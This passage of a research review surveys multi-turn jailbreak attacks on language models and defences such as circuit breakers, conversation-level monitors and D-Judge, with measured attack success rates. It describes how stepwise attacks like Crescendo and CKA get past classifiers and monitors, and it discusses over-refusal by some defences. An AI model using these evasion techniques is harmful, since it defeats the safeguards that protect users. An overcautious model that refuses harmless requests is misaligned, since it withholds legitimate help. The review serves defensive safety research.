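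The comparison also favours the single message in two ways. The human testers' messages were fixed, so nobody could adapt them to the new models' replies, and a person attacking these models live might have done better. The judge read only the last reply in each conversation, whereas the reply to a folded message could contain answers to every step.

Even so, folding preserved most of the attacks' effectiveness while reducing their average length from about 2,700 tokens to 1,100. Most of these attacks don't seem to have needed a long history or the model's own earlier answers. The order of the steps may still have mattered, because the folded message kept it. Some tactics, such as telling the model to continue from its own refusal, did depend on real turns.

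A multi-turn attack folded into a single message is a structured prompt, so the multi-turn and structured families overlap. A defence that looks for change across turns, such as rising risk, has no turns to compare in such an attack. It would have to recognise the separate steps within the message, or be paired with a check of each message for harmful content.

Folding also makes such a check easier in one respect, because everything the attacker asks for is in one place. Ha and colleagues tested the prompts on Llama Guard 3, a model from Meta that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It classified 66.1% of the original conversations as safe, but only 56.6% to 58.5% of the folded messages, depending on the format. The researchers' claim that folded messages are better at evading safeguards holds only if the attacker can try all three formats, since at least one of them passed 71.0% of the time.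 If the formats had succeeded independently of one another, at least one would have passed about 93% of the time, so they mostly got past the classifier on the same requests.

These models and the classifier date from 2024, and current ones may respond differently. But the conversion follows fixed rules, so it takes little work to apply to any set of test conversations. Developers who test a defence on multi-turn attacks could also run the folded versions, counting each format as a separate attempt.

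## Training models to refuse across a conversation

If models refuse unreliably in conversations because their safety training consisted mostly of single requests, the natural remedy is to train them on conversations. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that existing training was not enough. Experienced red-teamers attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat window. Up to three people tried each harmful request independently, for at most 30 minutes each, and an attack counted as successful only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both judged it so. The 537 successful conversations make up the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) dataset, which Ha and colleagues later converted into single messages.

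The table compares the testers' ASR on 240 requests with that of six automated single-turn attacks.

| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0.0% | Not tested | 70.4% |

DeRTa, from *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, trains a model to refuse partway through an answer. Cygnet is a closed commercial model, and its 0.0% comes from its developers' own tests. The study's best-known claim is that people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had reported single-digit success rates. This is true of latent adversarial training (which trains a model to stay safe while the trainers disturb its activations) and Cygnet, but not of circuit breakers, which people beat about half the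 time, or DeRTa, which automated attacks already beat fairly often.

The human attackers were more inventive than the programs and could also use several turns, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from the conversations. An automated multi-turn attack on the same kind of defence is a better test of that.

### What circuit breakers miss

Circuit breakers are trained on two sets of single exchanges, one harmful and one harmless. For each harmful exchange, the trainers compare the activations of the original model with those of the model in training, and minimise

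loss on harmful examples = max(0, cosine similarity of the original and new activations)

The loss reaches zero when the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, which disrupts the internal state that would have produced the harmful text. A second loss keeps the activations on harmless exchanges close to their original values.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, ran the Crescendo attack against a model with circuit breakers, 20 times for each of ten harmful aims. The attack succeeded 54.2% of the time, only slightly less often than against the original model. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks not used in the model's training. The 54.2% is approximate because the automated scores did not always match the researchers'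 own judgements of success.

To look for a cause, the researchers trained a small classifier to tell the activations of harmful responses from those of harmless ones. It was over 99% accurate on single exchanges. They then applied it to the final harmful answer in five conversations where they had jailbroken the model by hand, varying how many earlier turns the model received. The classifier labelled fewer of the answer's tokens harmful as the history grew, even though the answer's text stayed the same. The largest drop usually came with the first additional turn.

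Putting the whole history, including the model's earlier answers, into one user message gave nearly identical results. The shift therefore seems to depend on the content of the conversation rather than on the markers that show who wrote each part.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each message in a Crescendo attack looks harmless enough to keep the model's activations in a region associated with harmless text, so neither refusal nor the circuit breaker triggers. This is plausible, but they closely examined only five successful attacks on one small model, with no failed attacks for comparison. Their classifier was also trained only on single exchanges, so it may be unreliable on long conversations. A defence trained only on single exchanges could have the same weakness.

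### Choosing where to refuse

When a model is trained on conversations rather than single requests, its developers must decide at which turn it should refuse. If the bookshop's assistant refuses the first question about an alibi, it fails an ordinary customer, but if it waits until the customer asks for the murderer's name, it may already have given the ending away.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) show in *TRACE* how developers can build such training data. They took 300 harmful aims from two public benchmarks and set aside 120 for testing. Five automated attacks, including Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, generated 4,000 conversations with three target models. The researchers turned each conversation into several training examples, one ending at each user message.

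Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rated every example from 1 (harmless) to 5 (openly harmful). A rating of 1 or 2 meant that the model should answer, 3 that it should answer cautiously, and 4 or 5 that it should refuse. The researchers replaced the target model's reply with a refusal if the rating was 4 or 5, and otherwise kept it. The same conversation can therefore teach a model to help at first and refuse later. The method depends on good ratings, because the model learns to over-refuse if they rise too early and to give away most of the information before refusing if they rise too late.

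The researchers added 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 on sensitive but harmless subjects. The sensitive conversations escalate towards a request that the model should answer, which discourages it from treating escalation alone as proof of harm.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write a short assessment before each reply. The assessment lists signs of manipulation, compares a harmless and a harmful reading of the conversation, and gives a danger rating and a decision. Reinforcement learning then rewarded accurate assessments and replies that matched the correct decision. A correct rating earned a reward of 1. The penalty was 0.2 for a rating one point too high, 0.4 for a rating one point too low, and 1 for any larger error.

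### How well the training transfers

Miah and colleagues compared their model with earlier defences on seven multi-turn attacks. The table gives the ASR for four of the attacks and the average ASR across all seven. It also gives the share of harmless but sensitive prompts that each defended model fully answered, averaged over two test sets.

| Defence | X-Teaming | Crescendo | ICON | FITD | All seven | Harmless prompts answered |
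|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 74.2% | 86.7% | 80.8% | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Safety reminder | 71.7% | 25.8% | 61.7% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 61.1% |
| X-Guard | 58.3% | 28.3% | 65.0% | 37.5% | 44.4% | 87.5% |
| Red-Queen-Guard | 30.8% | 20.8% | 80.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 78.8% |
| STAIR | 44.2% | 10.0% | 69.2% | 24.2% | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 20.8% | 14.2% | 1.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 93.3% |

X-Teaming fine-tuned X-Guard on multi-turn attacks, but the paper's own attack still succeeded against it 58.3% of the time. On average, X-Guard stopped no more attacks than a simple safety reminder did, but it answered many more harmless prompts.

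Red-Queen-Guard was trained on preferences between responses to multi-turn attacks. The RED QUEEN dataset expands 1,400 harmful aims into 56,000 conversations using 40 templates, so many of the conversations have similar structures. None of the seven test attacks came from RED QUEEN, so the results measure transfer to other attacks. Red-Queen-Guard transferred fairly well to X-Teaming and Crescendo but hardly at all to ICON, which places a harmful request in an authoritative-sounding context.

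STAIR, which reasons about safety before answering, had the lowest average of the earlier defences even though it was designed for single prompts. It fully answered only about half of the harmless prompts, so part of its success probably came from refusing too much.

TRACE has the best overall results, but its training conversations came from five of the seven attacks in the test, so only the harmful aims were new for those five. Average ASR on them fell from 79.0% to 12.5%, a relative reduction of about 84%. On the other two attacks, FITD and AMA, it fell from 64.6% to 19.6%, a relative reduction of about 70%, so the training transferred to unfamiliar attacks, though somewhat less well. The same method gave a similar overall result on Qwen3-8B, reducing average ASR from 77.0% to 13.8%.

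Against AutoDAN-Turbo, a single-turn attack, the trained Llama model still failed more often when given more attempts, on 11.7% of requests within three attempts and 38.3% within ten. If every request had the same chance of failing on each independent attempt, a failure rate of 11.7% within three attempts would imply about 34% within ten. The training seems to have made each attempt less likely to work without making most of the requests safe from repeated attempts.

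These comparisons come from the developers of one of the defences, who had more reason to tune their own method than the others. Their harmless test sets consist of single prompts, so the 93.3% doesn't measure how often the model refuses late in a long, legitimate conversation. The assessments also use many extra tokens, averaging 251 per turn in harmless conversations and 521 during attacks.

### Better use of single requests

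Multi-turn training data may not be essential. In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an unrelated method of the same name, which trains on only 400 single harmful requests, each paired with a safe and a harmful response. They prove that a low training loss on single requests guarantees nothing about conversations without assumptions about how similar the two are. Their method tries to teach the model something that will carry over from single requests to conversations.

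For each token of a safe response, the researchers compare its probability in the original model with its probability in a copy from which the refusal direction has been removed. The difference between the logarithms, *r*, shows how strongly the token is associated with refusal. In "I cannot help", this signal may be strongest at "cannot", although the model starts to commit itself at "I". The method therefore gives earlier tokens some credit for what follows:

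*G*(this token) = *r*(this token) + λ × *G*(next token)

Suppose *r* is 0.6 for "I", 1.0 for "cannot" and zero afterwards. With λ at 0.5, "cannot" scores 1.0 and "I" scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.1, so training puts more weight on the opening. The method also lowers the probability of selected tokens in the harmful response and of likely alternatives to them.

This reduced the average attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 59.9% to 27.1% across seven multi-turn attacks, five of which adapt to the model's replies. Ordinary preference training on the same data left the rate almost unchanged at 58.9%, and five of the seven alternative training methods raised it. Training on single requests can therefore improve refusal in conversations, but the result depends heavily on the training method.

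The protection is still limited. X-Teaming succeeded 34.0% of the time against the trained Llama model and 76.7% against Qwen3.5-9B. Llama also refused 17.2% of harmless prompts, up from 5.5%. The results for Qwen3.5-27B are unreliable because the untrained model's multi-turn figures are identical to Llama's on all seven attacks, which suggests a copying error.

### Steering during a dialogue

A developer can intervene while the model is running instead of retraining it. *BarrierSteer* (2026) learns a boundary around safe internal states and pushes the model's activations back when they approach the unsafe side. Simpler steering methods apply the same push in every context, which can make harmless answers worse. With *BarrierSteer*, the developer can adjust the strength of the push without retraining. Stronger steering reduced the success rate of fixed attacks to zero on HarmBench, a public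 set of harmful requests, and often helped against an adaptive attack. Weaker steering is better for ordinary use.

These results do not show how well the boundary would work in a long conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model's internal representations of harmful answers come to resemble those of harmless ones as a conversation develops. If so, a boundary learned from single exchanges could fail to separate them. Training would probably need to include examples from different points in a conversation.

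*Steering Dialogue Dynamics*, by Hu, Robey and Liu, applies a similar idea to whole conversations. Miah and colleagues describe its method, the neural barrier function (NBF), as a filter. It represents the dialogue as a vector and checks whether the conversation is drifting out of a learned safe region. The filter doesn't need access to the model's weights, so it also works with closed models.

NBF's measured success depends heavily on the test. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it with prewritten attack conversations. It reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 62.1% to 24.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 71.0% to 19.4% on GPT-4.1 mini. X-Boundary, a method related to circuit breakers but aimed at multi-turn attacks, reduced Llama's ASR to 18.1%. In Miah and colleagues' tests on the same Llama model, NBF's average ASR was 50.6%, ranging from 7.5% for ActorAttack and ICON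 to over 85% for X-Teaming and Chain of Attack. The two studies also used different judges and requests, but the prewritten attacks may have made NBF look stronger than it is.

### Does more reasoning help?

Several of these defences train a model to reason specifically about safety. The evidence on whether general reasoning helps is mixed. Yang and colleagues compared multi-turn attacks with repeated single-turn ones, and also found that greater reasoning effort often made attacks more successful.

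*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) found a large effect in the other direction for one model. The multi-turn ASR of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast fell by about 45 percentage points, from 88.30% with reasoning off to 43.47% with it on. With roughly 470 attacks per setting, such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and benefits commercially from evidence that models are vulnerable, but has no obvious reason to exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. However, the study relied on success labels from Cisco's own testing process without rechecking them.

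The findings may be compatible, because Cisco compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Yang and colleagues looked at different amounts of reasoning. Some reasoning could help a model detect where a conversation is heading, while more could give it further opportunities to produce justifications for complying.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that models can do this after training on harmless reasoning tasks. Adding just 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training lowered ASR again without reducing reasoning ability, although the models still sometimes argued for complying. Like Zhu and colleagues' results, these findings suggest that what a model has learned to reason about may matter more than how long it reasons.

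Results on *SafeDialBench* (2025), an independent benchmark of multi-turn dialogues in six categories of harm, are another reason not to assume that reasoning models are safe. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, had an ASR of 43% to 74% depending on the category. This was not much better than the 53% to 77% for Baichuan2-7B, a small model not trained to reason. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. A proper test would run one model at several levels of reasoning effort, including none, with the same attacks, number of attempts and judge.

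### Results for more recent models

Cisco tested some of the most recent models in this research. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 2.19% on single prompts and 11.16% on multi-turn attacks. The rates were 2.74% and 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and 18.10% and 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's Nova Lite had a lower rate on multi-turn attacks, at 28.87% compared with about 64% on single prompts. The two tests used different sets of attacks, so these gaps do not measure the effect of conversation alone. They still show that a model's single-turn score is a poor guide to its multi-turn score.

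Cisco also calculated its multi-turn success rates per attack, and each conversation contained about five attacks on average. The share of conversations with at least one successful attack could therefore be higher than the published rates. Cisco tested the models without the filters and system prompts that a finished product might add.

*MultiBreak* is much larger, with 10,389 prewritten conversations covering 2,665 harmful aims. Song and colleagues built it by repeatedly training attack generators on the conversations that worked best against open models. They then used the same process to write 880 conversations against gpt-oss-20b and tried them on GPT-5. The table compares these conversations with three older datasets, as scored by two automated judges.

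| Conversations tested on GPT-5 | ASR, Llama Guard as judge | ASR, GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| MHJ | 8.7% | 42.2% |
| SafeDialBench | 1.0% | 43.4% |
| RED QUEEN | 0.9% | 51.1% |
| New MultiBreak conversations | 32.4% | 54.9% |

The new conversations are the most effective whichever judge is used, but the judges' results for the older ones differ so much that GPT-5's actual vulnerability is unclear. Comparisons with human labels don't show which judge is better overall. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Guard matched the human labels 92.6% of the time and the GPT judge 45.6%. On responses from GPT-4.1 mini, the GPT judge matched them 91.3% of the time and Llama Guard 79.2%. The researchers did not report a human check of the judges on GPT-5's responses.

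The broader SafeDialBench results are mainly for older models. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, 2026) reported attack success rates of 52% to 70% for most of them. They scored higher on identifying unsafe content than on handling it appropriately or maintaining a safe position. Safety scores stayed stable for three or four turns and then fell sharply. The paper attributes this to the gradual build-up of context, but the fall may partly reflect when the prewritten dialogues become openly harmful. Comparing them with equally long dialogues that become harmful earlier would help to separate these explanations.

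## Monitors that read the whole conversation

A developer can have a separate monitor watch a conversation instead of training the model to refuse throughout it. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that models recognise harmful content better when they evaluate text than when they write it, which is one reason to separate the two jobs. But a monitor adds delay, interrupts some legitimate users, and can only judge the content it is given.

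### What a monitor sees at once

A monitor's observation scope is how much it reads together. At turn scope, it reads a single message, perhaps with the answer. At session scope, it reads one conversation from the beginning. At linked-session scope, it reads several conversations that seem to come from the same person or group.

For example, suppose a customer asks the bookshop's assistant about a novel with four suspects, and a monitor has to block anything that gives away the murderer. The customer asks about the alibis one at a time, and the assistant answers truthfully.

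| Turn | Question | Answer | Suspects left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the butler's alibi genuine? | Yes | Doctor, niece, gardener |
| 2 | Is the doctor's alibi genuine? | Yes | Niece, gardener |
| 3 | Is the niece's alibi genuine? | Yes | Gardener |

A monitor that checks each exchange separately passes all of them, because clearing one of four suspects doesn't identify the murderer, but one that reads the whole conversation can detect that the third answer leaves only the gardener. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) makes the same point about real attacks. It adds that harmful instructions can also arrive in documents the model retrieves during a session, so a monitor needs to read those too.

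Session scope fails if the customer asks the three questions in three separate chats. To link the chats, the bookshop would need an identifier that persists across them, such as an account, a payment card or a device. It would also have to keep the chats for as long as an attack might take and decide which of them belong together. It would sometimes get this wrong, because a family may share one account and an attacker may open several.

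The people who lose privacy would mostly be people who have done nothing wrong. The bookshop can't know in advance which chats will matter, so it would have to store everyone's. Linked conversations also reveal more about a person's health, money or politics than any one of them does. Deleting records sooner would reduce the loss of privacy but shorten the period over which the monitor could detect an attack. Keeping only a risk score for each chat would reveal less, but it would not help detect the attack in this example, because each chat would have a low score.

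All the tests of the defences below treat each conversation separately, so they do not show how well any defence would work across linked sessions.

### Classifying a conversation

The most direct way to monitor a session is to give the whole conversation to a classifier. This takes a lot of compute because a typical language model compares every token with every other token. A conversation of 24 messages with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens, so it needs about 37.7 million comparisons in every layer.

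*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that reduces this computation by working in two stages. The first stage processes each message separately, which takes about 1.6 million comparisons for the same conversation, and summarises each message as a list of numbers. A second, smaller network then reads the summaries in order, along with who wrote each message, and can also refer back to individual words in any message. It outputs a probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

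Researchers at the security company Zscaler trained the classifier on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks. The safe half includes real chats and harmless conversations that are structured like attacks, for example by growing steadily more complex. The test set contains 8,182 safe conversations and 5,856 jailbreaks.

| Monitor | Jailbreaks detected | Safe conversations flagged | Alarms that were real |
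|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, reading up to four recent turns | 36.2% | 3.4% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% | 90.6% |
| First stage only, with the summaries averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% | 92.1% |
| Full hierarchical classifier | 92.1% | 2.8% | 95.9% |

The full classifier has an F1 score of 0.9394. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of jailbreaks detected and the share of alarms that were real. The paper reports an F1 of 0.8691 for Opus 4.7, but the rates in the table imply 0.840, so the classifier's lead is about 0.10 rather than the reported 0.07.

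The comparison with averaging shows that a monitor also needs a good way to combine the risk scores of individual messages. If one message in ten has a risk of 0.9 and the others 0.05, the average is only 0.135, so averaging can hide a high-risk message. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis that makes this objection to averaging in general.

The classifier's lead over Opus 4.7 probably overstates how well it would do on unfamiliar attacks. It was trained on the same kinds of attack as the test contains, while Opus is a general model. The researchers generated 3,211 of the 5,856 test jailbreaks themselves, and most of the safe test chats come from four public collections that also supplied training data. They removed duplicates, but calling the test out-of-distribution still seems generous.

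This test was also static, because nobody changed an attack in response to the classifier's decisions. The classifier judged each conversation up to the user's last message. Hu and colleagues define a measure of how early it raises an alarm but report no results for that measure, so the classifier might detect some attacks only after the model has given the harmful help.

### How many alarms would be real

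About 96% of the classifier's alarms were real, but this figure depends on the mix of conversations in the test, 42% of which were jailbreaks. In ordinary traffic, attacks should be much rarer. If *a* is the share of conversations that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *da* / (*da* + *f*(1 − *a*))

Suppose a monitor detects 94% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless conversations, and one conversation in 10,000 is an attack. In a million conversations, it would catch 94 of the 100 attacks and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of the conversations it flagged would be attacks. The other rows of the table use Hu and colleagues' published rates.

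| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Frequency of attacks | Real alarms per million conversations | False alarms per million conversations | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 94 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 92.1% | 2.8% | 1 in 10,000 | 92 | 27,997 | 0.3% |
| 92.1% | 2.8% | 1 in 100 | 9,210 | 27,720 | 25% |

The attack frequencies are assumptions, and the real ones will vary between services. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, the classifier must flag no more than about one in 10,900 harmless conversations for at least half of its alarms to be real. The same arithmetic applies to the classifiers that AI developers run on their own services.

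A second monitor that checks every alarm would help. If it had the same rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 10% of the remaining alarms would be real. The improvement would probably be smaller, because a harmless conversation that triggers one monitor will often trigger another.

Whether to block on an alarm also depends on the costs. If an alarm has probability *p* of being real, blocking is worthwhile when

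*p* × cost of letting an attack through > (1 − *p*) × cost of blocking a legitimate user

With *p* at 0.33%, blocking is justified only if an attack would do about 300 times as much harm as a wrongful block. Help with a weapon could easily do that much harm, but the ending of a novel would not.

### Adding up risk from turn to turn

THRD is a monitor that needs no training. In each turn, it prompts a language model to rate the risk of the user's message from 1 to 5 and to judge whether the conversation so far shows malicious intent. In some turns, the model also judges whether the assistant's answer might help someone do harm. If *R* is the rating of the current message, the combined score is

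*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × √(α*h*² + β*r*²)

Here *h* equals a constant γ if the history looked malicious in the previous turn, and *r* equals γ if the previous answer looked as though it might help someone do harm. Otherwise, each is zero. The weights α and β are constants. The factor in front of the square root falls from 1 to 0 as *R* rises from 1 to 5, so the history matters most when the current message looks harmless.

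For example, with invented values of 0.5 for α and β and 2 for γ, a message rated 2 scores 2.0 without warnings, 3.1 if the history looked malicious, and 3.5 if the previous answer looked harmful as well. THRD answers normally up to a score of 2.0, answers with extra caution up to 3.5, and refuses above that. It also adds a penalty when the score rises over three turns in a row, which would turn the 3.5 case into a refusal. As printed, the rule also applies when the score stays the same, so it could penalise long conversations in which nothing is getting worse.

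Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small models against X-Teaming and Tempest, an attack that explores several branches of a conversation. The table gives the ASR on HarmBench requests and the share of harmless prompts refused.

| Defence | X-Teaming, Qwen2.5-7B | Tempest, Qwen2.5-7B | X-Teaming, Llama 3 8B | Tempest, Llama 3 8B | Harmless prompts refused, Qwen / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
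| None | 100% | 84.3% | 86.7% | 84.7% | 9.6% / 16.0% |
| ProAct | 63.5% | 2.6% | 47.4% | 2.4% | 19.7% / 16.8% |
| SAGE | 86.2% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 6.7% | 61.2% / 99.6% |
| THRD | 4.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 12.4% / 18.8% |

The researchers applied ProAct and SAGE, which are defences for single prompts, separately to each turn. They say that no existing defence specifically targets multi-turn attacks, but NBF and several of the trained models in Miah and colleagues' comparison do, and these would have been harder to beat.

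Removing parts of THRD gives better evidence that it benefits from the history. X-Teaming's ASR on Llama rose from 1.6% to 26.1% without THRD's judgement of the history, and to 25.4% without its rating of the current message. But shuffling the earlier turns raised Tempest's ASR by only about half a percentage point, so THRD seems to depend more on what the earlier turns contain than on their order.

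Both attacks adapt to the replies they receive, but neither was built to exploit THRD's prompts or formula. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such an attack might do better, and they expect slower attacks to be harder to detect. THRD intervened by the second turn in 74% of the X-Teaming attacks on Qwen and 91% of those on Llama.

The over-refusal figures come from single prompts and probably understate the problem in conversations, because THRD refuses every message after its first refusal. If each harmless message had an independent 1% chance of triggering a refusal, about 18% of users would be locked out within 20 messages. The monitor also adds about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 with Llama on a single graphics card, mostly spent rereading the history.

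THRD checks an answer only after sending it, and uses the result in the next turn. Ma and colleagues argue that a single answer rarely completes an attack, and that checking each one before release would add overhead. In the bookshop example, however, the third answer reveals the murderer, and the user has already seen it by the time THRD uses the result of its check.

### When to step in

Like a model trained to refuse partway through a conversation, a monitor can step in too early or too late. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, turn this into a precise target for a monitor called TurnGate. It reads the history, the new question and the model's proposed answer before the user sees that answer. For a harmful goal *g*, the right moment to block is

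*t*\* = the first turn at which the history, question and proposed answer contain enough for a capable person to achieve *g*

If no turn meets this condition, *t*\* is infinite and the monitor should never block. In the bookshop example, *t*\* is turn 3. But if the assistant were about to answer the third question with "I'd rather not say", the monitor should not block that turn. A monitor that reads only the customer's questions cannot distinguish these two cases.

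To train TurnGate, the researchers built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID) with an automated attacker called CKA. CKA pursues a harmful goal through harmless-looking questions and tries another route when an answer doesn't help. After each answer, an automated evaluator checks whether the conversation now contains enough information to achieve the goal. If it does, the conversation ends and that turn is labelled *t*\*. The dataset covers chemistry and cybersecurity, with 8,000 harmful conversations and 8,000 harmless ones that use similar technical language.

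The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pass or block each proposed answer, then used reinforcement learning to improve its timing. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for passing answers before *t*\* and blocking at *t*\*, and penalised it for missing attacks, blocking harmless conversations and blocking too early. The table shows results on goals that were not in the training data.

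| Monitor | Harmless conversations never blocked | Attacks blocked at *t*\* | Attacks blocked early | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reading questions and answers | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2, reading questions only | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on whole-conversation labels | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
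| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 84.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

Training on whole-conversation labels produced a monitor that missed few attacks but blocked 39% of harmless conversations, so labelling the decisive turn helps. Reinforcement learning then cut missed attacks by about 20 percentage points. Blocks before the decisive turn rose by 13 points and blocks at that turn by only 7, so most of the improvement came from blocking early.

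The benefit of reading the answers is less clear. GPT-5.2 missed fewer attacks when it read only the questions, but it also blocked many more harmless conversations. The two versions also used different prompts. Training TurnGate with and without the answers would be a fairer test.

TurnGate blocked 16.6% of harmless conversations, which is high for a method that the researchers describe as having low over-refusal. The rate should be lower in ordinary traffic, because these test conversations were designed to resemble attacks. But they also resemble the work of chemists and security staff, who would suffer most from wrongful blocks.

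Shen and colleagues also ran CKA live against TurnGate, so the attacker could change its approach after a block. Attacks succeeded on 26% of goals after one round of five attempts and on just under 68% after five rounds. If the rounds had been independent, 26% would have grown to about 78%. The best of the other monitors let through about 77%. This is an adaptive test, but TurnGate was trained on data that CKA produced. TurnGate also reduced attack success against a different automated attacker, but by less.

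It also works less well on subjects it wasn't trained on. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for one trained on cybersecurity. The version trained on cybersecurity missed 41.2% of chemistry attacks, compared with 11.8% for the one trained on chemistry. The share of missed attacks more than doubled in both cases, though the researchers call this loss moderate.

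A milder response than blocking would make mistakes about timing less harmful. THRD's middle band lets the model answer with extra caution, and Shen and colleagues suggest safe replies that redirect the user. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes a monitor that warns the main model of a possible risk instead of refusing on its behalf. The paper reports that this monitor, trained on dialogues labelled by people, reduced ASR by 51.2%. Under TurnGate's definition, a less detailed answer could delay or prevent *t*\*, so the monitor could prompt the model for one before it blocks anything.

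### When the user already knows part of the answer

TurnGate's definition has a weakness when the user already knows part of the answer. In the bookshop example, suppose a customer has read half of the novel, knows that the butler and the doctor are innocent, and asks only whether the niece's alibi is genuine. The reply lets the customer identify the murderer, but the conversation clears just one suspect. If the monitor counts only the information in the conversation, the conversation never reaches *t*\*.

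The definition refers to "a capable person", who presumably has some background knowledge, but does not say how much. A monitor designed for a customer who knows nothing will act too late for anyone who knows something. A monitor designed for a customer who may already have ruled out any two suspects has to block the first question about an alibi, whoever asks it. More prior knowledge can only move *t*\* earlier, so no single setting suits both a newcomer and someone who has almost worked out the answer.

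If the customer mentions having ruled out the butler and the doctor, the monitor can take this into account, but an attacker has no reason to mention it. Knowledge from an earlier chat causes the same problem, because a monitor that reads only the current session cannot distinguish a customer who asked about two alibis yesterday from one who read about them in the book.

The definition still works reasonably well when the model is the user's main source of information, as it is for CKA. For subjects where attackers may already know a good deal, a developer could also block certain facts that are dangerous to someone who has the rest, at any point in a conversation. This would give part of the job back to a monitor at turn scope and would mean refusing some legitimate experts.

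### Misleading the attacker

Automated multi-turn attacks usually depend on their own judge, which scores how close the attack is to its goal after each reply. The attacker uses the score to decide what to send next. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) interferes with this feedback instead of trying to detect the attack. It rewrites every answer so that it means the same but looks more harmful to an automated judge. The attacker may then build on a message that achieved nothing, or stop because the attack appears to have succeeded.

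To train the rewriter, the researchers collected pairs of answers that mean the same thing but received different harmfulness scores from Llama Guard. They fine-tuned a small model to turn the lower-scoring version into the higher-scoring one, then trained it to prefer rewrites with higher scores. A separate model checks that the original and the rewrite each imply the other, and the rewriter tries again if they don't.

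The researchers tested D-Judge on GPT-4o with 159 harmful requests. They judged success by the model's original answer, so the rewriting could not distort their own measurements.

| Defence | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Average of five multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 73.0% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, classifying individual turns | 54.7% | 58.0% | 40.4% |
| NBF, following the conversation | 75.5% | 64.8% | 50.2% |
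| Temporal Context Awareness, rescoring the conversation each turn | 76.1% | 67.7% | 54.2% |
| D-Judge | 12.0% | 17.0% | 8.6% |

Two monitors that follow the whole conversation did worse here than one that classifies each turn separately. Reading more of the conversation therefore does not help much unless the monitor also recognises what it reads.

Part of D-Judge's success comes from attackers that stop too soon. When X-Teaming continued after its judge gave the highest score, its ASR rose from 17.0% to 30.8%. Telling the judge that answers might have been rewritten left ASR at 17.0%. Changing the judge had a larger effect. On a different scoring scale, ASR with D-Judge was 6.4% when the attacker's judge was GPT-4o and 34.8% when it was GPT-5.4.

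These tests are only partly adaptive, and they don't cover the main weakness. Gong and colleagues state that D-Judge is unlikely to remain effective against attackers who prepare their prompts on another model and don't need feedback from the defended one. Wei, Lee and Erichson's results suggest this concern is realistic, since a shortened version of an attack often still worked in a new conversation. A person reading the answers could also see that an attack had not yet worked and carry on. And because the rewriting preserves meaning, any harmful help the model gives still reaches the user.

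The drawbacks for ordinary users were fairly small. D-Judge barely changed GPT-4's ability to follow instructions and lowered its score on a general conversation test from 8.99 to 8.34. Because D-Judge has to rewrite and check a complete answer before sending it, a typical 400-token answer would take about three seconds longer at the published speed. A deployer who also runs an output monitor should apply it to the original answer, because the rewriting could cause extra false alarms.

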